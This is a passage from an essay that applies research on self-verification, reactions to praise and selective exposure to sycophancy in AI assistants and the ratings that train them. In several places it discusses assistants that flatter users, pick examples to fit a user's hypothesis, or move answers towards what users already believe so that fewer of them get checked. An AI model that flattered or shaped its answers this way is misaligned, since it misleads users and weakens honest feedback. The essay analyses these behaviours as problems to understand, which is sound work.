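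Asking raters to slow down might therefore reduce flattery but encourage another kind of sycophancy, agreeing with users who think poorly of themselves. The plan has two faults, but an assistant that calls the user hopeless at business to match their own opinion goes beyond the facts just as much as one that calls them gifted.

The prediction extends beyond people who are depressed or have low self-esteem. The encyclopedia entry *Self-Verification* notes that people with high self-esteem also seek negative evaluations of their flaws. A confident novelist who is sure her dialogue is wooden may distrust an assistant that praises it. Her certainty matters because, as Giesler and colleagues note, people tend to seek confirmation of self-views they hold firmly but favourable feedback about those they are unsure of.

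How an assistant words its praise may also matter. Ashokkumar and Swann cite experiments by Kille and colleagues (2017) on compliments from romantic partners. People with low self-esteem who thought of a compliment as about a specific act were as pleased by it as people with high self-esteem were. After a minute's thought, a user with low self-esteem might therefore accept "your list of suppliers is thorough" more readily than "you have a real instinct for business".

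To test the prediction, researchers could ask users how good they are at a task and how sure they are of that, then show each user two answers of similar quality. One would praise the user's ability, and the other would agree with a criticism the user has made of themselves. Half the users, chosen at random, would rate the answers within a few seconds, and the rest would rate them after a minute's thought. The extra time should reduce the preference for praise mainly among users who think poorly of themselves. If it reduced the preference equally among users who think well of themselves, general suspicion of praise would be a better explanation than self-verification.

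## Liking, belief and choice: the meta-analysis of praise against self-consistent feedback

People can enjoy praise, doubt that it is true and still choose to hear from a critic. In 1975 the psychologist Shrauger suggested that experiments on feedback kept contradicting one another because people's feelings about feedback depend on how favourable it is, while their belief in it depends on how well it fits their self-view. But each experiment in Shrauger's review had measured only feelings or only beliefs, so some other difference between the experiments might have produced this pattern.

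### Feelings and beliefs in the same people

In *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987) measured both reactions in about 100 students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social confidence. Each student read a speech aloud, believing that someone was watching through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation, which the researchers had in fact prepared in advance. Some students read that they seemed socially self-confident and at ease with strangers, and others that they seemed anxious and doubtful of their social competence. All the students then rated the evaluation, their own mood and the evaluator.

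| | Positive self-view: praised / criticised | Negative self-view: praised / criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the evaluation (5 to 45) | 32.5 / 10.5 | 20.6 / 29.2 |
| Mood (0 to 89, higher is better) | 67.1 / 55.1 | 59.9 / 52.0 |
| Liking for the evaluator (2 to 18) | 12.9 / 7.0 | 12.9 / 10.1 |

Students with positive self-views rated praise 22 points more accurate than criticism, while those with negative self-views rated criticism about 9 points more accurate than praise. But both groups felt better after praise, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. So students with negative self-views tended to believe criticism and feel worse after reading it.

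Liking for the evaluator fell between the judgments and the moods. Students liked the admirer more whatever their self-views, but the preference was stronger among those with positive self-views. In a statistical analysis of which answers went together, only liking was linked to both the judgments and the moods.

The order of the questions also mattered. Students who had read praise scored about 15 points higher on mood than those who had read criticism when they reported their mood first, but only 5 points higher when they judged the evaluation first. Swann and colleagues could not tell whether judging the evaluation had dampened the students' feelings or the feelings had faded in the meantime.

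The experiment has two weaknesses. The students with "negative" self-views averaged 46 on a scale with a midpoint of 48, so most probably felt unsure of themselves socially but did not think they were hopeless. Two observers who watched the speeches also rated these students as less sociable and confident than the others, so the critical evaluation may have described them more accurately, as in the experiment with depressed participants.

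### Pooling the studies

More than two decades later, Kwang and Swann gathered the studies that had measured both people's self-views and their reactions to feedback. From each study they took an enhancement effect (the main effect of favourable feedback) and a verification effect (the interaction between favourable feedback and self-view). They then averaged each effect across studies, giving larger studies more weight.

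| Response | Studies | Enhancement (r) | Verification (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings, such as mood and liking | 25 | .29 | .13 |
| Judgments, such as accuracy and who deserves credit | 38 | .18 | .30 |
| Seeking feedback | 19 | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | .05 | .19 |

The first two rows are consistent with Shrauger's suggestion. The last two are relevant to the idea that people want confirmation only from partners who will stay, but half of the ten "high-risk" results come from married couples. Kwang and Swann classified these results as high-risk because the traits involved were global or central to the relationship.

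The averages for feelings combine very different results. Studies of liking for an evaluator or partner gave .34 for enhancement and .35 for verification, so liking again reflected both. Studies of satisfaction with the feedback gave .62 and .03, the most lopsided result in the review. If that is right, people are satisfied with praise almost regardless of whether they think they deserve it. But these figures come from only three studies with 608 participants, 389 of them in one study. Another of the three recorded students' reactions to a midterm exam, where a high mark is useful as well as flattering.

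### Problems with the statistics

Kwang and Swann also tested whether the gap between the two effects was larger than chance would produce, but they used the wrong sample size. A t-test divides an average difference by its standard error, which shrinks as independent observations accumulate, and a t above about 2 conventionally counts as significant. Each study supplies one pair of effects, so the 25 studies of feelings give 25 observations. Kwang and Swann counted participants instead and reported a t of 39 with 4,111 degrees of freedom. With 25 in place of 4,112, the same formula gives a t of about 3.

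The meta-analysis lists every study in its tables, so anyone can redo the comparison with each study counted once and weighted equally. For feelings, enhancement leads by an average of .19 (t = 3.8). For judgments, verification leads by .13 (t = 3.0). The difference between feelings and judgments therefore remains, but it is far less certain than the published tests imply. For feedback seeking, verification has no clear lead (.09, t = 1.4).

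Kwang and Swann also report that enhancement had the stronger influence on how accurate people thought feedback was, but their own averages are .31 for enhancement and .33 for verification. Their test probably included four studies that they had excluded as unsuitable, because the degrees of freedom they report, 1,831, are one less than the number of participants in all 19 studies of accuracy. With those four included, the averages are .27 for enhancement and .20 for verification, so enhancement does have the stronger influence. Without them, the two effects do not differ significantly (t = 0.8).

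Kwang and Swann first analysed all the studies and then removed some, which raised the verification effect on judgments in general from .25 to .30 and left enhancement almost unchanged. Their reasons for the removals are mostly sensible. One removed study, for example, compared people's opinion of their social skills with their reactions to a spatial task. They also dropped the exam study from the analysis of judgments because it had statistically removed students' expectations, which probably hid the influence of their self-views, yet they kept it in the analysis of feelings. Dropping it there too would change little, giving .27 and .14.

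Even a correct test would not show which motive is stronger in general, because both effects depend on how researchers design their experiments. Recruiting only the most confident and least confident fifths of students, as the 1987 study did, makes the verification effect larger than it would be among ordinary students. More extravagant praise or harsher criticism could change the enhancement effect.

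### Whether the founder's stake affected the result

Swann co-wrote ten of the 19 studies of feedback seeking. The weighted average effects in those ten are .05 for enhancement and .23 for verification, compared with .37 and .26 in the nine studies by other researchers. The verification effect is about as strong in the other researchers' studies as in Swann's, which is reassuring for the theory, but they also found a substantial enhancement effect that is nearly absent from his.

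The way Kwang and Swann recorded results may be part of the reason. Their table lists an enhancement effect of exactly zero for five of Swann's ten studies, perhaps because they entered zero when an article reported only that an effect was not significant.

This difference between laboratories may also explain why their results differ between choosing feedback and rating it. They report that verification is stronger when people choose which feedback to see (.32 against .18), while enhancement is stronger when people rate how much they would like to see each kind (.41 against .27). But Swann co-wrote five of the six choice studies. Among the eight rating studies, his three show no enhancement effect, and the other five all show a sizeable one.

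Not all the errors favour Swann's theory. For judged accuracy in the 1987 experiment, the original test statistics imply an r of about .41 for enhancement and .67 for verification, but the meta-analysis lists .30 and .28. Correcting that entry would strengthen the evidence for verification, though the two would remain tied on accuracy overall. Kwang and Swann also report no check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones.

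### Whether feelings show what people really want

A defender of self-enhancement could accept the split between feelings and judgments but argue that feelings matter most. On that view, someone who enjoys praise and then calls it inaccurate still wants it, and their judgment only reflects what they think they can have. This resembles Sedikides and Gregg's view of people with low self-esteem.

Kwang and Swann reply that people's feelings are no better a guide to what they want than their choices are. They also suggest, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that praise feels good because it usually comes with something else, such as a pay rise or a friend. A person may therefore be pleased by what they expect to follow the praise. An experiment could test this by giving people praise from which nothing could follow. The 1987 evaluation came close, since it was a stranger's first impression,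 and it still improved people's moods, although they might have reacted out of habit.

For ratings of an assistant, the dispute matters less than it does in psychology, because training uses raters' responses but not their reasons.

### Good points first, but criticism of the bad ones

Most people think well of some of their abilities and poorly of others. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, surveyed 486 students about five attributes, such as intellectual ability and skill at sports. Of the students with very low self-esteem, 80% rated themselves above average on at least one attribute, while 65% of those with very high self-esteem rated themselves below average on at least one. A person might therefore want praise for one attribute and criticism of another.

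In their first experiment, women answered questions for a computer program that supposedly analysed personalities. They then ranked the five attributes by how much they wanted the computer's feedback on each. For each attribute, they also chose two questions from a list of six. Three of the six invited praise ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three invited criticism ("In the area of sports, what is this person's largest problem?").

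The main analysis covered the 20 women who thought they had one clearly good attribute and one clearly bad one. Half ranked their best attribute first, and 5% ranked their worst first. But when they chose two questions about their worst attribute, an average of 1.25 invited criticism. Global self-esteem made no detectable difference to which questions they chose, so women with high self-esteem also tended to ask for criticism of their weak points.

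The preference for hearing about good points is much better established than the preference for criticism of bad ones. The preference for criticism was not quite statistically significant (p = .056), and it disappeared in the full sample of 42, with women choosing one question of each kind. In another experiment, 26 students chose between two people they had just met, one who had praised their worst attribute and one who had criticised it. Sixteen preferred the critic, which is suggestive but not significant on their ratings (p = .069). When choosing between that critic and someone who had praised their best attribute, 22 of the 26 chose the person who had praised them.

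Swann and colleagues attribute the difference to how negative a self-view is. People want criticism of an attribute only when they are sure the attribute is bad, and those with slightly negative self-views don't prefer criticism. Someone could also ask about their biggest problem at sports because they want to improve.

The meta-analysis includes two of these experiments, both with an enhancement effect of zero. That figure is reasonable for the choice between praise and criticism of a given attribute, but it leaves out participants' strong preference for hearing about their best attribute, which is arguably the clearest self-enhancement in the article. Participants in Sedikides's 1993 study likewise directed their probing questions towards their good traits.

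### Evidence since the meta-analysis

No later meta-analysis appears to have repeated Kwang and Swann's (2010) comparison. Anseel and colleagues (2015) pooled research on the related question of what leads people to seek feedback and how they seek it. More recently, Ashokkumar and Swann cited the 2010 review as evidence that people like positive feedback more than negative feedback, even when it seems too positive.

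Newer experiments support parts of the split between feelings and judgments. In *A boost in self-esteem after positive social evaluation*, positive words from other people raised participants' mood by 1.8 points on an eight-point scale compared with lukewarm words, and negative words lowered it by 1.2. *Self-discrepancy and elaboration of self-conceptions as factors influencing reactions to feedback* (1999) found that people's feelings depended more clearly on how favourable the feedback was when they had a less developed idea of themselves in that area. Their judgments depended more clearly on how well the feedback fit their view of themselves when that view was well developed.

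The evidence on choice is more mixed. Two preregistered studies in *Says Who?* again found that people preferred feedback that fitted their self-views, but a recent preprint, *Robust preferences for information that violates one’s self-perception*, reports the opposite for feedback from questionnaires and an algorithm. Israeli students rated themselves on a range of traits and a week later completed short questionnaires about those traits. They then received invented scores, some close to their own ratings and others about 30 points away. In the second study, students rated the accuracy of the matching scores at about 93 out of 100 and the others at between 36 and 48. Yet they gave up part of a cash bonus to retake questionnaires whose scores had differed from their self-ratings, and to avoid retaking those whose scores had matched.

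The students may have wanted to correct a wrong result, which would be a form of self-verification. To rule this out, the researchers ran another study in which 50 students chose between seeing their own rating of a trait again and seeing an algorithm's score for it. All but one mostly chose the algorithm's score. This is a weak test of the wish for confirmation, because people learn nothing from seeing their own rating again, while the algorithm's score could have confirmed that rating. The retaking results are more informative because they show that people found one source more accurate but chose to return to another.

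### What the question on the rating form rewards

The split between feeling and judgment implies that the wording of a rating question affects which answers win. This leads to a prediction: **"how satisfied are you?" should reward praise more than "how accurate was this?", and neither question is neutral.**

Suppose the person with the houseplant plan thinks they are bad at business, and the assistant tells them they have a real instinct for it. They would probably give the answer a high rating for satisfaction, because it was pleasant to read, but a lower one for accuracy. Someone who thinks they are good at business would give it a high rating for both, even though the plan leaves out the cost of replacing dead plants.

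Most raters asked about accuracy would therefore still rate praise above criticism. Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70% of people in an unselected sample have positive self-views. If 70% of raters reacted like the confident students in the 1987 study and 30% like the unconfident ones, the average accuracy rating would be about 13 points higher for praise than for criticism, on a scale from 5 to 45. Real raters would be less extreme than those students, but praise would probably still score higher.

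The prediction applies to an assistant's remarks about the user. When an answer contains a claim that raters can check, such as the price of a plant, asking them about accuracy should reward correct answers more directly. It is harder to predict which of two answers people will mark as better, because this is a choice and the evidence on choice is mixed.

Researchers could test the prediction by showing users a flattering and a candid answer about their own work and randomly assigning them to rate either satisfaction or accuracy. The flattering answer should have a larger advantage among users who rate satisfaction. A third group could rate accuracy first and then satisfaction. If judging accuracy dampens feelings, as the 1987 experiment hints, the flattering answer's advantage in satisfaction should be smaller in this group. A fourth group could wait equally long before rating satisfaction,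 to separate the effect of judging from that of delay.

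## Trusting a source because it agrees: an AI personality test and the credibility explanation

People with a low opinion of themselves tend to find criticism more accurate than praise, and in Swann's experiments they often chose to meet the critic. Swann thinks they wanted confirmation. The psychologist Aiden Gregg, who has defended the enhancement motive with Sedikides, thinks they chose the critic because they believed the criticism. In *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?* (2009), he argues that they would be glad to learn the critic was wrong.

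The two explanations differ on how users will respond to an AI assistant that contradicts them. If users want confirmation, they will mark it down even when they have good reason to trust it, but if they want a source they can believe, evidence that it is reliable should make them more willing to listen.

### Believing a critic without wanting to

People often do things they do not want to do, such as giving up free time for administrative work, so a person who picks a critic does not necessarily want criticism. Gregg argues that reason imposes obligations much as a job does. He calls this idea "raison oblige", after noblesse oblige, and sums it up as "Credibility generally trumps desirability." On his account, people cannot believe whatever they like, and they have to accept some unwelcome claims because they seem true to them.

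His example is a duckling that is sure it is ugly and longs to be a swan. A second duckling on the pond thinks it is beautiful, and a third thinks it is ugly. If the first duckling wants to learn about its looks, it has no reason to consult the admirer, who it believes is mistaken. The critic might know something, so the duckling goes to the critic, although it would love the admirer to be right.

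The credibility explanation covers much of the evidence for self-verification. People in a hurry accept praise because they have no time to judge whether it is true. Self-verification is stronger for firmly held self-views because the surer people are of a fault, the less believable they find a compliment. Gregg reread three remarks that Swann and his colleagues published to illustrate the wish for confirmation. All three arguably concern how accurate the critic is, and only one mentions feeling at ease.

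Gregg adds that if people with low opinions of themselves wanted those opinions confirmed, criticism should upset them less than it upsets confident people, since it would satisfy one motive while frustrating another. The 1987 experiment on social confidence found no clear difference. Kwang and Swann's later review also found that the fit between feedback and self-view affected people's feelings less than their judgments.

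The credibility explanation accounts better for why people avoid an admirer than for why they seek out a critic. People who are already sure they have a flaw have little to learn from hearing about it again. Gregg says only that people must find a source believable before they think it worth consulting, which doesn't explain why they then consult it. They may hope for details, since someone who has noticed that you are awkward with strangers may also have noticed what you do wrong.

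### Do people want the criticism to be true?

Earlier experiments had asked people which feedback they wanted and how accurate it was. In two questionnaire studies, Gregg also asked whether they wanted the feedback to be true.

In the first, 179 participants, mostly female students, completed a self-esteem questionnaire and then imagined hearing two sets of statements about themselves, one flattering and one critical ("As a person, I don't think much of you"). The lower people's self-esteem, the more plausible they found the criticism and the less plausible they found the praise, with correlations of about .4. But nobody much wanted the criticism to be true, and people with low self-esteem wanted it slightly *less* than others did (r of about .2). They also expected, more than others did, that both praise and criticism would disturb their sense of who they were. Self-verification theory predicts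 this only for praise.

In the second study, 141 high school students and parents said whether they saw themselves as attractive or, for others, as intelligent. They then read about "Chris", who had supposedly met them and formed an opinion that either matched or contradicted their own. People with negative self-views again found a critical Chris more accurate and a flattering Chris less accurate, with correlations of about .5. But participants wanted Chris to be right when he was flattering and wrong when he was critical, regardless of how they saw themselves.

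These results are good evidence that people can believe criticism without wanting it to be true, but weaker evidence that people choose critics because they believe them. In the second study, people with negative self-views found a critical Chris more accurate than others did, yet were no keener to spend time with him. Gregg counts this against self-verification theory, but it also fits poorly with his own view that people seek out evaluators they find believable. In any case, few participants had negative self-views. A quarter thought they were unattractive, and fewer thought they were unintelligent.

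Gregg acknowledges that participants only imagined the feedback, and that he inferred the role of plausibility without demonstrating it. But he argues that if the wish for confirmation is strong enough to drive people's choices, they should notice some trace of it when they imagine being criticised.

### Blood pressure after praise

People might not notice such a wish, or might report the feelings they think they should have. In *Consistency Over Flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013) therefore measured reactions that are harder to control. They gave about 150 students at Berkeley and Harvard a mock job interview. Each student gave a speech to two interviewers, who soon interrupted to praise or criticise it and then kept smiling or frowning through five minutes of questions.

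Students reported better moods after praise than after criticism, whatever their self-esteem. But their blood pressure during the questions tended to rise more after criticism if they had high self-esteem, and more after praise if they had low self-esteem (a statistically significant interaction, p = .017). Judges who watched silent videos of the Berkeley students found a similar interaction in their faces and posture. The Harvard students made collages afterwards, and professional artists rated those by students with low self-esteem as more creative if the interviewers had criticised those students.

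This is the best evidence against Gregg's claim that confirmation makes no difference to how people feel. However, the evidence for an interaction between self-esteem and feedback is stronger than the evidence that praise stresses people who think poorly of themselves. Among students with low self-esteem, the difference in blood pressure between praise and criticism was only marginally significant, and their faces and posture did not differ reliably. The clearest blood pressure result was that criticism raised it more in students with higher self-esteem. Ashokkumar and Swann describe the reaction to unwelcome praise as threat, but blood pressure can also rise when people are just vigilant.

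Ayduk and colleagues concede that students with low self-esteem may have reacted as they did because they did not believe the praise. If you think you are giving a poor speech and two interviewers beam at you, you may well wonder about their motives.

In an unpublished experiment by Pinel and Swann, which Gregg discusses, people with negative self-views became more anxious after praise when it came from a credible source. This is harder to explain by disbelief. Gregg suggests that they were distressed to realise they were not entitled to believe the praise. But a credible source would entitle them to believe it, so the finding fits self-verification theory better.

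### When a psychologist disagrees

Changing how credible the source is separates the two explanations more directly. *Says Who?* did this in two preregistered studies with 342 adults who had clearly positive or negative views of their social skills. After some tests, participants learned of two assessments of their skills, one favourable and one unfavourable. They read a brief description of each and chose which to read in full. Some participants believed a student had written the assessments, and others believed an experienced psychologist had.

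Participants preferred the assessment that matched their self-view when it came from a student, but not when it came from a psychologist. According to Science in Poland's *Me, myself and I*, people with negative self-views who came to the laboratory significantly preferred the psychologist's favourable assessment, while participants in an online version preferred neither assessment.

The result is a problem for the idea that people seek confirmation to protect a stable view of themselves. An expert's contradiction is harder to dismiss than a student's, so it threatens that view more. If people wanted above all to protect their self-view, they should have avoided the psychologist's contradiction more than the student's, but they avoided it less.

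Ewa Szumowska, who led the research, explains that people usually think they know themselves best, so they assume that anyone who disagrees is probably wrong. A psychologist is one of the few people who might know better. Participants differed in how much authority they granted to themselves and to psychologists, and these differences also affected the results of the second study. *Says Who?* concludes that credibility "often" drives the self-verification effect, so a wish for confirmation may still drive it in other cases.

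### How agreement becomes evidence

If a new thermometer reads 70°C in boiling water, you will blame the thermometer, because you are surer of water's boiling point. People can test a critic the same way, by comparing what the critic says with something they are sure is true of themselves.

In *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, Markant (2025) turns this reasoning into a model based on Bayes' rule. In the model, a person is unsure whether they have a certain trait, such as friendliness, and whether the source is reliable. A reliable source is always right about the trait, while an unreliable one guesses and is right half the time.

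Let p be the probability you give to having the trait, and r the probability you give to the source being reliable. If you think you have the trait and the source agrees, then

new r = r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × 0.5)

If the source disagrees, 1 − p replaces p. Suppose you are 90% sure that you are friendly and think the source is as likely to be reliable as not, so r is .5. Then r rises to .45 / (.45 + .25), or .64, if the source agrees that you are friendly, and falls to .05 / (.05 + .25), or .17, if it disagrees.

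The table gives the results for someone who is 90% sure of a trait and someone who is 60% sure. In the last two columns, the source comments on four separate traits, and the person is equally sure of each.

| How sure you are | One agreement | One disagreement | Four agreements | Four disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | .55 | .44 | .67 | .29 |
| 90% | .64 | .17 | .91 | below .01 |

When people lean toward a view, disagreement lowers their trust in a source more than agreement raises it. If they are 90% sure, a source that has disagreed once must agree three times before their trust in it rises back above .5. If they are 50% sure, neither agreement nor disagreement changes their trust, because they have nothing to test the source against.

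After one disagreement, the person in the model lowers their belief that they are friendly from 90% to 75%, but they attribute the disagreement mostly to the source being unreliable.

If you trust the source from the beginning, however, a contradiction changes your view of yourself more than your view of the source. Suppose you are 95% sure that a psychologist is reliable and 90% sure that you are friendly. If she tells you that you are not friendly, your trust in her falls only to 79%, while your belief that you are friendly falls to 19%. That would explain why people wanted to read a psychologist's contradiction but not a student's, since only the psychologist's had much chance of changing their minds.

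A source can also build this kind of trust by agreeing first. If it agrees with you about four traits you were 90% sure of and then contradicts you about a fifth, your belief in the fifth falls to 29%. Markant suggests that therapists may need to confirm some of a patient's beliefs, even negative ones, before the patient will listen to anything else. An assistant that agrees with everything would gain the same influence without earning it.

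That depends on what people think a bad source does. In the model, an unreliable source guesses at random, so repeated agreement is unlikely unless the source is reliable. If the source is instead either reliable or a flatterer who always agrees with you, one agreement at 90% lowers your trust slightly, from .50 to .47, and a single disagreement proves that the source is not a flatterer. Users who expect assistants to flatter them should therefore be more impressed by disagreement than the table implies.

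Users who do not expect sycophancy can be misled by it even if they are unbiased. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who assumes that an assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world, when the assistant has picked them to fit the user's hypothesis. Each example makes the user more confident without providing any evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

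### An AI personality test

Markant tested the model on people recruited online and analyzed data from 156 of them. Participants first rated how well each of 16 traits described them, from 0 to 100. Some traits, such as "respectful" and "rude", were central, meaning that people see many other traits as depending on them. Others, such as "prudent" and "finicky", were peripheral. Participants then answered three job-interview questions in writing, believing that an AI model would use their answers to predict their personality.

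Each participant saw four predictions, such as "Yes, you are friendly" or "No, you are NOT rude". The predictions either all matched the participant's own ratings or all contradicted them. They concerned either central traits that the participant had rated at the extremes or peripheral traits that they had rated near the middle. Participants rated the AI's reliability before and after seeing the predictions, on a scale from "no ability" to "perfect accuracy".

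Markant reports the results as F values, which compare differences between groups with differences among people in the same group. With this many participants, an F above about 3.9 is statistically significant.

| What differed | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions matched or contradicted self-ratings | 118.29 | below .001 |
| Traits were central or peripheral | 6.02 | .02 |
| Interaction between the two | 28.22 | below .001 |

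The first effect is very large, equivalent to an r of about .66. The interaction fits the model's prediction that people rely more on stronger beliefs when they judge a source. When the traits were central, agreement raised the AI's perceived reliability more (p = .04) and disagreement lowered it more (p < .001).

However, as Markant points out, the confirming predictions were also mostly flattering. Most participants thought well of themselves, so predictions that agreed with them described them as respectful and not rude, and predictions that disagreed were insulting. Participants may have called the AI unreliable because they disliked its predictions.

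The interaction does not rule out self-enhancement. Participants rated the central good traits as more desirable than the peripheral ones, and the central bad traits as more undesirable. Hearing that you are not respectful is a worse insult than hearing that you are not prudent, so self-enhancement would also predict a stronger reaction to the central traits. To separate the explanations, researchers would need participants who are sure of their faults. If these participants rated an AI as more reliable after it confirmed those faults, flattery could not be the reason.

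Participants also rated how interested they were in the AI's predictions about further traits. They were more interested if the AI had agreed with them so far (p = .03), as the model predicts. They were also more interested in predictions about good traits than about bad ones, even though they were about equally sure of both. The model does not account for this, because the only motive it includes is the wish to learn. Sedikides found a similar preference when people chose which questions to ask themselves.

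### A correct assistant and a confident user

Flattery matters less when the predictions are about other people. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. For each couple, people made a prediction, saw a computer model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

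In a pilot study, people had felt confident about the first 20 questions and had mostly agreed on the answers, though the majority was wrong about six. Each participant saw the predictions of one of three models. All three were right 70% of the time, but they agreed with the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the questions. The more often a model agreed with participants, the more accurate, competent and reliable they thought it was.

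People who had seen the most agreeable model were also more likely to switch to its answers on ten further questions than people who had seen the least agreeable one (d = .49), although all three models gave identical answers. This was true even on questions the models got wrong.

Agreement seems to matter much less when people are unsure of their own answers. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. On ten hard cases, a computer model's predictions matched each participant's nine times, five times or once. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much participants later relied on the computer model. Markant's model predicts this, because agreement is weak evidence when you are unsure of your own answer. But participants had been told at the start that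 the computer model's probabilities were well calibrated, so they had less need to judge it by whether it agreed with them.

Together with Markant's calculation, these experiments support a prediction about AI assistants: **a confidently mistaken user can reason soundly and still rate a correct assistant as unreliable.**

Suppose the person with the houseplant plan is 90% sure that a third of the offices in town will sign up, and has no idea how good the assistant is. The assistant candidly tells them that the estimate is far too high. By Markant's formula, they should now think there is a 17% chance that this assistant is reliable, compared with 64% for an assistant that endorsed the estimate. They would rate the flattering answer higher, which would be reasonable given the evidence they had. They would also have less reason to believe the candid assistant's other point, that they have left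 out the cost of replacing dead plants.

Asking such users to be fair or to think harder would not help much, because they held their mistaken belief before they read the answers. Averaging over many raters would not help either if they share that belief, because they would all mark down the same correct answer. Judging a source by whether it agrees with you works well when your confident beliefs are mostly right. But Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show in a mathematical model that small biases in people's own reasoning can produce large differences in which sources they trust.

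The prediction is less certain when an answer is an estimate instead of a yes or no. An assistant that knew the local office market might say that 4% of offices will sign up, while one that knew nothing would have little reason to stray far from the user's figure. A surprising estimate can therefore be a sign of knowledge. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look reliable. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best to have the assistant exaggerate. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best to move some answers towards what the user already believes, because users check those less. The model assumes that the user's starting belief is sound, so it does not cover a user who is confidently wrong.

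If users judge an assistant by whether it agrees with them because they lack better evidence, information about its accuracy should change their ratings. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people after the first 20 questions that their model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. After that, how much people relied on the model depended mainly on its accuracy, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect. Chatbot users rarely have an accuracy figure for the question they are asking. AI companies advertise their models' scores on mathematics tests, but as Cheng and Reshidi point out, these scores are little help to someone with a question about their business.

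## Choosing and judging information about the world: selective exposure and uneven scrutiny

A confidently mistaken user who distrusts a correct assistant could still discover the mistake by reading the case against their own view, or by checking every answer equally carefully. But in psychology studies, mostly of beliefs about politics, health and business, people tend to choose reading that supports their views and to examine claims that contradict those views more closely than claims that agree with them.

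### Choosing what to read

In an early experiment on selective exposure, Adams (1961) asked mothers whether heredity or environment matters more in a child's development. The mothers could then hear a speech for either side, and most chose the one that favoured their own view.

Later experiments usually ask participants to report an opinion or make a decision, such as whether a shop should renew its manager's contract. Participants then see titles or short summaries of articles, half on each side, and pick which to read. Researchers count how many of the chosen articles support the participant's position and how many oppose it.

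Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 such studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average people preferred supporting information, with a d of 0.36. A d can be converted into odds with the formula

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × d)

which gives 1.92. If people have to pick one of two articles, odds of 1.92 to 1 mean that about 66% pick the supporting article and 34% the opposing one. The press release, University of Illinois' *Those unsure of own ideas more resistant to views of others*, gives 67% and 33%.

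Hart and colleagues write that people are "almost two times" more likely to select supporting information, but this holds only when people choose one of two articles. In some experiments they could pick several. If half of them picked a given opposing article, the same odds ratio would mean that 66% picked a given supporting one, about a third more.

The average also combines very different results. Some groups strongly preferred opposing information (the lowest d was −1.50), while one group of smokers strongly preferred supporting information (d = 3.32). The average preference for supporting information was larger when people chose what to read (d = .41) than when they rated how much they wanted to read each item (d = .26). Giesler and colleagues' depressed participants likewise showed a stronger preference in their choices than in their ratings.

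### What strengthens the preference, and what reverses it

Hart and colleagues assume that people want both to defend their views and to be accurate. To see when each motive prevails, they compared groups that differed in commitment, confidence and other respects. The table uses only studies that varied the condition in question within the study, because comparisons between studies could reflect other differences. Each percentage is the share of people who would pick the supporting article out of two, calculated from d.

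| What varied | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | .43 (69%) | .15 (57%) |
| Confidence in the view | .19 (59%) | .53 (72%) |
| Relevance to lasting values | .80 (81%) | .33 (65%) |
| Closed-mindedness | .69 (78%) | .11 (55%) |
| Quality of the supporting information | .55 (73%) | −.01 (50%) |
| Quality of the opposing information | .38 (67%) | .13 (56%) |

Commitment was high when people had, for example, freely spent a lot of time or effort on something, as the author of a business plan usually has. Issues such as abortion counted as relevant to lasting values, but a decision about hiring a particular person did not. The figures for values and closed-mindedness are less certain than the others because each is based on only six groups. Across all the studies, the gap for values was smaller (.51 against .24).

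Hart and colleagues judged the quality of information by its supposed source, which in one experiment ranged from an economics professor to a 15-year-old student. People were less willing to read opposing information when an expert had written it, though a desire to be accurate should have made them more willing. This fits a wish to defend their views, since a professor's objection is harder to dismiss than a teenager's. In an experiment by Lowin (1969), confident participants even preferred opposing information when its sources were poor. People who choose to read the other side may therefore do so because they expect it to be easy to refute.

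The finding on quality seems to conflict with *Says Who?*, in which people no longer preferred confirming assessments once a psychologist had written them. This may be because people accept that a psychologist might know more than they do about their social skills, but don't think any expert can overrule them about abortion.

Hart and colleagues found, surprisingly, that people who were surer of their views were more willing to read the other side. They suggest that confident people expect to be able to refute what they read. But the result is fragile. It was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allows for real differences between studies. Their measure of confidence also included things like good mood and low anxiety. In two studies by Brechan (2002), one of the co-authors, the more confident people had the stronger preference for supporting information (1.72 against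 1.07, and 1.79 against 0.99).

People preferred supporting information when it was more useful for a task (d = .54). When opposing information was more useful, the preference reversed (d = −.39), so only about 33% of people would pick the supporting article.

The reversal comes from 11 groups in five research reports. It was strongest among people who had to argue for the side they opposed, such as supporters of abortion rights preparing a talk against abortion (d = −1.26). Results for the five groups that expected to debate an opponent ranged from −.55 to .47. Hart and colleagues treat usefulness as a sign that people want to be accurate, but a debater who studies the other side's arguments may only want to win.

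Even so, the user who plans to rent houseplants to offices might welcome objections if they had to defend the plan at a bank next week. They would need to know what the bank was likely to ask, even if they didn't want to find out whether the plan was sound.

The preference for confirming information was about as strong when the issue could affect people's own lives as when it could not (.22 versus .28, a difference that could be due to chance). It was also no weaker when people could still change their decision, and one analysis found it was stronger. By contrast, Gregg and colleagues report that when people seek feedback about themselves, they want accuracy more before a decision than after it.

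### Avoiding the other side, or never meeting it

Selective exposure became a major topic through Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger proposed that conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, and that people who have committed to a view avoid this discomfort by seeking information that supports the view and neglecting information that challenges it.

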